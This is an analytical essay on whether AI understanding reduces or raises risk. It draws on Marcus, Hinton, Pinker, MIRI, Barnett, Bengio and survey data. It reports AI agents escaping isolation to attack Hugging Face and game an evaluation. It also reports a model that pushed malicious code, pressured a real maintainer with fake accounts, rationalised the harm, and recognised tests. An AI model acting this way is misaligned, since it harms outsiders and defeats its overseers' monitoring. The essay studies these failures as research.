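Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to make a million decisions a year. It gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. Employees check 90% of the decisions and correct every error they see. The other 10% contain about 2,000 errors, which reach customers.

The company then buys a better system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time and makes 5,000 errors. The employees are impressed and stop checking 60% of the decisions, so 3,000 errors reach customers. That is 50% more than with the old system, even though the new one makes only a quarter as many errors.

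The calculation is:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share unchecked

The error rate fell to a quarter of what it was, so the company could have let the unchecked share rise from 10% to 40% without doing more harm. Above 40%, harm increases because trust has grown faster than accuracy. The formula also separates the machine's fault from the users' mistake. A system that understands its task better should have a lower error rate, and people who believe it understands will leave more of its work unchecked.

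These figures make the old system look better than it is, because they are calculated as if employees catch every error in the decisions they check. If employees miss 20% of those errors, 5,600 errors get through in total with the old system and 3,400 with the new one. The new system does less harm whenever employees miss more than about 6%. But people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking hard. If employees missed 10% of errors when mistakes were common and 50% once they became rare, 3,800 errors would get through with the old system and 4,000 with the new one, so the new system would again do slightly more harm. Better models can therefore make things worse, but how often they do depends on how people check.

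People may also lose the ability to check AI's work. Narayanan worries that people who rely too much on AI will lose the skills that real expertise depends on. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, thinks a society that hands over most of its thinking is a greater risk than a takeover by machines. A company that noticed its 3,000 errors could go back to checking more decisions, but only if it still employed people who could recognize a bad one.

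### Invented cases, a Nazi chatbot and a break-in

Three failures from 2025 and 2026 show how far a lack of understanding explains what went wrong.

By 2025 courts had punished so many lawyers for citing cases invented by chatbots that, in Narayanan's view, newspapers had largely stopped reporting it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal lawsuit in California, one lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who turned it into a brief. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge overseeing that part of the lawsuit found the brief persuasive at first, and discovered the errors only when he looked up the cases to learn more. In May 2025 he ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

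Poor understanding explains quite well why a language model would invent citations. Anyone who grasps what a citation is for knows that a made-up one is worse than none. But it doesn't explain how the citations got into a brief, since law firms already check the work of junior colleagues, and looking up 27 cases takes an afternoon at most. The lawyers skipped a check that their profession requires, so I think poor supervision is more to blame.

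In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler on the social network X. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus notes that xAI traced the episode to three small changes, and he infers that the company controls its model largely by trial and error. One of the changes was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A new employee given that instruction wouldn't think the company wanted praise for Hitler, so this looks like one of Wiener's literal wishes. But Marcus observes that most rival models don't behave this way. They work on the same principles and presumably share the same gaps in understanding, so those gaps can't explain why Grok was worse. Marcus's view that xAI either skipped the usual tests before release or did them badly is a better explanation.

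The third failure is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which LeCun blamed on bad sandboxes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A lack of functional understanding doesn't explain this well, because the agents needed a good deal of it to organize a break-in. They resemble the machine in Wiener's war game, which pursues points at the expense of what the points were meant to measure.

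Supervision failed badly, since nobody stopped hundreds of agents from using a message board that shouldn't have existed. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic now operate on such a scale that they can be "completely blind to what their systems are doing". Ronacher is an outsider, but the message board is evidence for this suspicion.

All three failures became public because somebody eventually noticed them. This argument is mainly about errors that nobody catches, so we can't use famous cases to estimate how common those errors are.

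### Marcus, Hinton and a chicken called Henrietta

Gary Marcus has a low opinion of language models and strongly wants to regulate them. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he explained that he thought language models had little to do with superintelligence, but he feared what he called "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that millions of people use and that developers connect to everything else. He argued that power matters most and often comes down to access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

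Marcus cited the same CAPTCHA experiment as Wright. Wright sees in it a machine that can read people, but Marcus thought it showed a danger simply because the trick worked and a criminal could use it. Two months later he gave CTech (2023) another example, AutoGPT, in which one bot gets another to write code. He expected it to create security holes because it didn't understand security.

Hinton disagreed with Marcus about how much models understand, and made fun of him in a talk in Toronto in October 2023. Chatbots sometimes make false statements with complete confidence, which most people call hallucination and Hinton calls confabulation. He said people do it all the time, and gave Marcus as an example. Marcus says that neural networks stitch together text from the web, but Hinton said they store only weights, not text, so Marcus was "just kind of making up how he thinks it works."

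Marcus replied early in 2024, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, that he had never claimed networks keep copies of their training text, and that "pastiche" was an analogy. But he added that the weights can still regenerate long passages almost word for word, as The New York Times showed with about a hundred examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI. He is right, and Hinton's remark that networks don't store text doesn't answer this point. It doesn't follow, though, that most of what a model writes is regenerated, and the proofs of 2026 can't have been.

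Marcus argued that human errors differ from ChatGPT's confabulations. ChatGPT once stated that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He thinks it may have confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who worked on the book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He said he had never met anyone who would make up such a thing, apart from people with certain disorders or people who were joking. He added a general lesson from psychology, that the same error can have quite different causes.

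Hinton has a better example than Marcus himself in John Dean, an adviser to President Nixon. Dean testified about White House meetings before the public knew that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes and found that Dean had sincerely described conversations that hadn't happened the way he said, though he was right about the cover-up as a whole. So healthy people do invent details and believe them. But Dean was reconstructing events he had lived through and kept the gist, while ChatGPT's claim that Marcus had a chicken had no basis at all. Hinton is right that memory is reconstruction in both cases, but the results differ, as Marcus says.

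The difference in results matters more for judging danger than the similarity in mechanism. Courts have learned over centuries how witnesses go wrong, and they use cross-examination and documents to catch their mistakes. If machines made the same kinds of mistakes as people, the same precautions would work on them. But Marcus's chicken suggests that some machine errors will appear where nobody thinks to check, because no human would have made them.

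In his last reply, Marcus allowed that models might have some shallow understanding, but said it was "at best superficial", and that this was why they were unreliable and couldn't check their own facts. By deep understanding he means roughly what a world model provides, along with the ability to reason about causes. The taxi network trained on Manhattan's shortest routes fits his explanation, since it had no reliable map of the city and a few detours were enough to cause errors.

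### From 1% to 3%

In a March 2023 tweet, Marcus mentioned a 1% chance of doom. He then explained that the number was only a thought experiment. Later that year, in *p(doom)*, he distinguished extinction from "p(catastrophe)", the chance of an incident that kills at least 1% of the population. He found extinction hard to take seriously, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. A catastrophe seemed much more likely to him. He imagined criminals who bet against the stock market and use AI to shut down the American power grid. The United States then wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war.

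In the same essay, Marcus attacked LeCun, who shares his doubts about language models but not his alarm. LeCun had argued that people will set the agenda for intelligent machines. Marcus called this circular because it assumes that people can do so, which is the point in dispute. Two people can thus agree that models lack understanding but disagree about the danger because only one of them trusts companies to keep control.

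Marcus still considered extinction extremely unlikely in May 2025, but that July he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" because of Musk. He did not think models had started to understand more, and he described Grok as a long way from AGI. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus listed what it would take to wreck the planet, including a reckless person with worldwide influence and a poorly controlled, "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)" AI, and decided that Musk came close to meeting the description.

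This figure is low by the standards of the debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Musk's own estimate at around 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. But p(doom) is a poor measure of how worried Marcus is, because it leaves out nearly everything he worries about and wouldn't count even an event that killed 80 million people.

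Marcus doesn't appear to have announced a new number since. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might be gone within five years. On September 10, 2026, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that machines are neither superintelligent nor trying to take over, and that nobody has convincingly explained how they would kill everyone. He also accused "doomers" of enriching the companies they fear, saying investors put in more money after each warning. But he called part of Coxon's account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of how people at the two companies think, in a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

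Marcus's policy demands have changed less than his estimates of the risk. TerraDaily reported that in May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that AI needed a national or international agency to govern it. In 2025 he also called for legal liability, audits and treaties. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he said on television in October 2026 that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough. Hinton wants much the same from Congress, although he thinks models understand and are even conscious.

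In one argument, Marcus treats the lack of understanding as a danger in itself, whatever users believe. "You can't really align them," he said of language models in December 2025, meaning that developers can't make them reliably do what people want. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), his reason is that they lack world models. Telling a model not to harm people does little good if it can't work out which actions would harm them.

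"Can't" is too strong. Marcus himself observes that other companies' models behave better than Grok, so developers can evidently align models to some degree. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents also counts against his argument, because what the agents were pursuing seems to have caused it more than any failure to predict the results. Still, a system that can't tell what would hurt someone can't reliably avoid it, and to address that part of the problem, Marcus wants machines that understand more.

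## Why understanding might make AI safer, and the reply that knowing is not caring

Marcus sees better understanding as one part of making AI safe. Other people go further and expect a system that understands us to be safe for that reason alone. They reason roughly like this:

1. The disasters people fear from a powerful AI would come from its misreading what somebody asked for, as Wiener's literal-minded machines do.
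2. An AI capable enough to cause such a disaster would understand what people mean.
3. It therefore wouldn't misread the request, and the disaster wouldn't happen.

Language models have made step 2 more plausible than when people first made this argument. Step 1 is the weak point, because an AI that understood a request could still cause a disaster if it didn't want what the person wanted.

### Pinker's brilliant imbecile

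The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. He goes through the standard horror stories, including an AI that floods a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam and one that puts everyone on a dopamine drip when told to make people happy.

Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but ruins everything through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker argues that interpreting what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so an engineer couldn't forget to install them. He says only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter"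 by lifting the head waiter into the air.

This is a good argument against a superintelligent machine that gets its orders wrong, but it conflicts with another of Pinker's arguments. Earlier in the same piece, he dismisses the fear that AI will seek power because he thinks people confuse intelligence with motivation. He had made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If that is true, an AI could know exactly what people want without wanting it too. Yet his argument about orders assumes that an AI that understands what people want will also want it.

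Pinker could reply that engineers will build AI to do what it is told, so it only needs to understand what that is. That is reasonable, but then people are safe partly because the engineers gave the machine the right goal, and not only because it understands. Pinker does rely on engineers, whom he expects to develop AI gradually, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it, as they do with other technologies.

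### Bensinger's genie

Rob Bensinger, a longtime writer for MIRI, the nonprofit that answered Searle, replied to this argument in 2013, five years before Pinker's book came out. His post "The genie knows, but doesn't care" was partly an answer to Richard Loosemore, who thought a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would never have become powerful.

Bensinger imagines someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the superintelligence must have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it, or malicious. But a superintelligence is neither stupid nor weak, and nobody designed this one to hate people, so the wisher concludes that the story is impossible. Bensinger replies that the superintelligence understood the wish perfectly and acted on its own values, which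 had never been the wisher's.

Bensinger thinks it is hard to program an AI to do what people mean, mainly because programmers have to write its goals at the start, before it is intelligent enough to tell them what they should have written. Later it may understand their intentions better than they do, but by then it is pursuing their flawed goals, which give it no reason to switch. If they also told it to adopt better goals once it was smart enough, they would still have to specify what "better" means with the same imperfect understanding. He also expects developers to produce intelligence before good values, since intelligence helps with nearly every goal and caring about people helps with very few.

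MIRI's 2017 research agenda, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), draws a parallel with humans. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't feel obliged to serve that purpose and haven't concluded that contraception is abhorrent.

The parallel shows that a creature can know its maker's purpose without sharing it, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI will do. Natural selection couldn't explain its purpose or correct people who ignored it. Our ancestors also had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them care about it. A language model, by contrast, has a usable concept of human welfare before its developers begin to shape its behavior.

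Bensinger is right that understanding doesn't guarantee good behavior. But his reasons for expecting bad behavior depended on two assumptions that language models have put in doubt: that programmers would write an AI's goals in code, and that the AI would understand people only when it was already too powerful to correct.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, raised this point in October 2023 in response to years of stories about genies that take wishes literally. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a machine that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. The user wishes for her to be farther from the center of the building, and the machine throws her out of it. The machine has a button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids any future in which somebody presses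 it, so a burning beam kills the user first. Nate Soares of MIRI used a gentler example in a 2017 talk. In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps going until it has flooded the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

GPT-4 understood that it shouldn't throw anyone's mother out of a building. But Barnett put a note at the top of his post to make clear that he wasn't accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would be ignorant of human values. He distinguished between specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them. Specifying them means producing a function that rates how good any described outcome is, in a form people can inspect and use. An AI's understanding of our values isn't enough, because the AI might lie about them or keep quiet.

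Barnett argued that MIRI had considered both tasks difficult. He quoted Soares, who wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. GPT-4 also generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that specifying values was turning out easier than MIRI had expected, and that its researchers should think it somewhat more likely that people will build AI that does what they intend. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anything.

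### Why reality "bites back" at false beliefs

All three researchers replied in the discussion under Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well contain ball bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect anyone to build it. Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper, where he had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

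Bensinger expects an AI's preferences to be harder to get right than its predictions, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. If a fault in its reasoning gives it wrong ideas about human psychology, the same fault will probably spoil its chemistry and economics too, so training that makes it more competent tends to remove the fault. Bad values don't reduce competence in this way, since a cruel chemist can be as good at chemistry as a kind one. Training for competence should therefore teach an AI a great deal about morality without making it moral.

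One participant objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes, so if half of a model's training examples penalize bad behavior, the model will be penalized as much for bad values as for mistakes in chemistry. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve that, it will behave just like an AI that wants diamonds for their own sake. Training that only rewards behavior can't distinguish between the two.

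The example shows that good behavior in training doesn't prove good values. But it gives no reason to think the pi calculator is the more likely result, and the objector doubted that training would produce that goal without anyone rewarding it. Optimists and pessimists still disagree mostly about which goals training tends to produce, and how well a model understands English doesn't settle that question.

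People also argued about whether GPT-4's moral judgment was useful at all. A defender of MIRI's view said that "ask GPT-4 what's good" was no more of a breakthrough than dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answered. Critics replied that a stranger would be too slow and would know nothing about the decision, while a language model can read everything the AI has read, at the same speed, before each step the AI takes. This is a good reply, provided that the AI has to act on the answer.

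### What each side had predicted

Much of the debate was about who had said what. MIRI's researchers had predicted that a superintelligence would understand people, as Barnett agreed, but not that a much weaker system would. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such good language skills before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English."

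This mistake matters more than MIRI's researchers acknowledged. Bensinger's argument about timing assumed that understanding would come too late to help people choose an AI's goals. Instead, it came while developers could still retrain the systems, and they now use some models' judgments of good and bad behavior to train others. Early understanding is a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, though nobody knows by how much. Developers no longer have to describe human values in code, but they still have to make a powerful system act on them.

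Both sides suggested tests. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and asked his critics to name a moral judgment that models would still be unable to make in 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the kind of indirect answer safety researchers later proposed, that the machines should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

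These would be good tests of understanding, but the two sides disagree mainly about caring. Vojta Kovařík, another participant, was willing to say that current models care about our preferences, but doubted that this would last when the systems became more powerful and people put them under more pressure. He suggested a more relevant test, saying he would become more optimistic if developers built a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.

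A year later, Barnett restated his claim in terms of behavior, writing that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, not with the rigid literalness of the old thought experiments. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he gives another reason for optimism, arguing that even AIs with goals unlike ours would probably campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing them. He could therefore remain fairly calm even if he lost the argument about GPT-4. Yudkowsky's alarm likewise doesn't depend on any doubt about GPT-4's understanding.

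### Agents that plan in English

Yudkowsky considered deep learning in general very bad news, because nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from its weights. But he saw one small piece of good news in language models. If they ended up at the center of advanced AI, he wrote, human sentences might become an essential part of how it thinks.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had built a much more optimistic case on this possibility in their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, as they use the term, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary text. In a Stanford experiment that year, researchers placed 25 such agents in a simulated town. They gave one agent the written goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, and it started inviting the others.

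Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents ease the old problem of machines following a goal literally and missing what was meant. The designer of an ordinary learning system has to express the goal as a numerical reward, and usually leaves something out. A language agent can take its goal in English and use its language model's common sense to interpret it.

Stating the goal in words also helps with a subtler problem, in which a system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right. The program had no way to learn that the goal was to get the coin rather than to reach the right-hand end, but a language agent can read that in its instructions.

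People can read those instructions too, along with the agent's plans. Someone who finds a dangerous plan can stop the agent or edit the text.

The obvious objection is that a neural network still writes and interprets all this text. It may have picked up tendencies in training that don't appear in the plan, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that researchers can test whether the text guides the agent by changing the text and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. A second objection, which has grown stronger since 2023, is that developers now reward models for completing long tasks, and this can bring back the problems that English instructions were supposed to solve. Supervisors also need time to read the plans, and the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack could write more in an hour than a person could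 read in a week.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did change the text. Its investigation began with an accident in July, during its test of the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations.

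In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation to find out why it happened. On a long task, a model regularly summarises its work so far in writing and continues from that summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

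After about four of the additions, Mythos 5 began answering more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs. They found it worrying that the instruction didn't always work, although developers would normally put it somewhere more prominent than a summary. But the instruction stopped the attack in 22 runs, while 16 pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer had not stopped it in any run.

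Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared in this experiment often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and behavior depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models, all made by Anthropic.

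### Indifferent, thoughtless or mistaken?

Perhaps Mythos 5 believed it was only attacking characters in a test. In the original run it called its targets "personas", and cybersecurity exercises do contain invented people. This would be a good excuse in some other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and a person given the same information might well have believed they were in a simulation.

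The excuse is much weaker for the institute's incident, because Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it had written in its own summary that the maintainer was real. It also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was fake. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they saw favored the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Honest mistakes would have gone in both directions. Mythos 5 also gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

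The model may instead have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. A long technical problem may not bring up the issue of harm the way a direct question does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training in good behavior may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Similarly, a driver who is late for work may speed without thinking about the danger, even though he knows speeding is dangerous and would say so if asked. But a lapse of this kind can't explain the runs in which the model considered the harm and then argued it away.

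Indifference would explain why 16 pieces of evidence made no difference. It doesn't explain the excuses so well, because a system that didn't care whether the maintainer was real would have had no reason to argue that he or she wasn't. (Training might have taught the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, whatever it goes on to do.)

The evidence best fits a model that has some concern for people and rules but a stronger tendency to finish its task, and that tendency distorts its judgment of the facts. This is still a guess, because the researchers couldn't inspect how Anthropic had trained the model, and much of their evidence is the model's own account of its reasoning. If it is right, Mythos 5 is closer to the combination Pinker thought absurd than to Bensinger's genie, which sees everything clearly and doesn't care. The model could plan an elaborate deception, yet it mistook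 a real person for a prop because of a file.

The incident partly supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope. The researchers say that reading the model's reasoning was crucial to understanding what had happened. But motivated reasoning can also mislead a supervisor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified.

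### Newer models attacked less, with an exception

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

If better training produced this improvement, it would support Barnett's side, because developers could then bring a model's behavior closer to what it already knows. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognize that somebody was testing them. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently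 attribute the improvement to better training.

OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, tried to deliver malicious code more often than its older ones. GPT-5.5 never tried, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. When GPT-5.5 stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack, and seldom wrote that the attack was wrong, which makes its clean record less impressive.

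Pinker's reassurance depends on testing, but greater understanding makes tests less informative, because a model that can recognize a test may behave well only while it is being tested. The July incident was itself a test, which gives some reason to doubt his idea that engineers find the problems before anything can go wrong.

Such incidents seem to be rare. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins it described. The search didn't cover the institute's test. These results are consistent with Barnett's claim that models usually do what people intend, but even rare failures are a concern when a system performs millions of tasks.

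### Bengio's Scientist AI

Mythos 5 gave better answers than its actions would suggest. Yoshua Bengio proposes, in effect, building a system that answers questions but does not act. He and his colleagues described the design in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he is now developing it at LawZero.

Scientist AI would have two main parts, one that produces theories to explain the available data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty as probabilities. Chatbots learn to imitate what people write, including when people are lying or pursuing some aim, whereas Scientist AI would treat a sentence as something to explain. If it read "the earth is flat", it should learn that somebody wrote those words, perhaps because they believed them or wanted attention, and still give a very low probability to the earth being flat.

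Such a system could help human scientists and also guard an ordinary AI agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had chosen. The limit would have to be low, because an agent that took a million actions, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, would cause harm about ten times on average.

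In the institute's experiment, when the summary contained enough evidence, Mythos 5 condemned the attack if asked and carried it out if not asked, so a separate guard with the same knowledge could have blocked it. In the original situation, without the added evidence, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to miss the problem even when asked, so a guard that shared its beliefs could have let the attack through. Bengio's use of probabilities would help, because a guard doesn't have to be sure that the maintainer is real. A 20% chance should be more than enough reason to stop an attack.

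Bengio's approach requires a system that understands the world very well but has no goals of its own. A commenter on Barnett's post thought accurate prediction might be an easier aim to train into an AI than human values, which would favor the approach. But he didn't know whether it was also easier to train in than a hidden long-term goal that happened to produce accurate predictions.

Even an honest predictor can influence what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If developers reward a system whenever its forecasts come true, it may learn to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio hopes to avoid this by training the system to match what the data support, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. But a scientist also has to decide which experiments to run and which ideas to explore, and it's unclear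 how much of that a system can do before it is effectively pursuing goals.

The most practical doubt is that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Max H, a commenter in the same discussion, observed that a GPT model only outputs probabilities for the next token, and that any agency comes from the program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on the results. Someone could likewise ask Scientist AI which step is most likely to achieve their goal, carry out that step and ask again. They would then have an agent with an excellent understanding of the world and whatever goal they had chosen. AutoGPT, the program Marcus worried about, did this with GPT-4 within weeks of that model's release.

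## What surveys and experiments show about the link

So far, nearly everyone in this dispute has been a prominent person with a theory. Surveys can show whether researchers in general fear AI more if they believe it understands, and experiments can show whether changing how an AI is described makes people find it more dangerous. The link looks weak in both, partly because few of these studies cover both understanding and danger.

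### What 327 language researchers believed

In the most relevant survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, whether they agreed with 32 statements. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Their results cover the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

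Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. For a model that also learned from images or other kinds of data, 67% agreed. About a third (36%) agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Michael and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of statements in their survey. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who agree more with one statement tend to agree more with the other, negative if they tend to agree less, and close to 0 if there is no tendency either way. Belief that text-only models could understand language had a correlation of 0.42 with belief that recent work was a significant step towards AGI, the second-strongest link between statements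 from different parts of the survey. This link fits the way Hofstadter and Bengio revised their forecasts a few months later.

The link between views on understanding and views on catastrophe is weaker. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between different parts of the survey, and this pair isn't among them. The weakest correlation listed is 0.28, so this one must lie between −0.28 and 0.28. They show it only as a shade of color in a large grid.

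That range allows for a fairly big difference of opinion. Of the respondents who expected future NLP research to do more good than harm, 32% considered an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect this. That gap of 28 percentage points was still too small for the list. If we treat every answer as yes or no, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that about 49% of those who believed that language models understand considered catastrophe plausible, against 22% of the rest. A correlation of 0.1 would mean 41% against 31%, and a negative correlation would mean that those who believed models understand were less likely than the rest to consider catastrophe plausible.

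If belief that language models understand raises fear only by making AGI seem closer, it should have a small positive correlation with belief in catastrophe. Suppose belief in progress towards AGI has a correlation of 0.3 with belief in catastrophe. Belief in understanding has a correlation of 0.42 with belief in progress, so its indirect correlation with belief in catastrophe would be about 0.42 × 0.3, or 0.13.

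### Alarm that goes with a low opinion of the technology

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which looks for sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together. It first finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between respondents, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. An answer's weight in a combination is called its loading.

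Belief that text-only models could understand language had the largest loading (0.36) in the first combination of answers, which the researchers named "scaling maximalism". People who score high on it also tend to think the field doesn't focus too much on building larger models and the carbon footprint of training isn't a major concern. Belief in catastrophe isn't among the five main answers in this combination, but it is among those in the third, "deep learning pessimism", with a loading of 0.25. The other main answers in the third are that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that most work on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact won't be good.

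The fear in this third combination sounds more like Marcus's than Hinton's, because it goes with a low opinion of the technology and the people developing it. But the first combination accounts for only 11.7% of the variation between respondents and the third for 5.2%, so most of the variation fits neither pattern. The method also makes the combinations uncorrelated by design, so we can't treat their independence as a finding about researchers.

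Women's answers also count against a simple link between understanding and fear. Only 37% of women agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men. Yet 46% of women considered catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. The figure was 53% among respondents from underrepresented minorities. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups are more pessimistic about whether people can manage more dangerous technology later because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. If believing that models understand were the main source of fear, women should have been less worried than men. Women who believed this may still have been more worried than women who didn't.

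### Why a weak correlation might hide strong opinions

Respondents who considered catastrophe plausible described a wide range of scenarios in their comments, according to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the survey's organizers. In one scenario, similar to one Wiener feared, a system fails in a situation unlike anything in its training and triggers a weapons launch.

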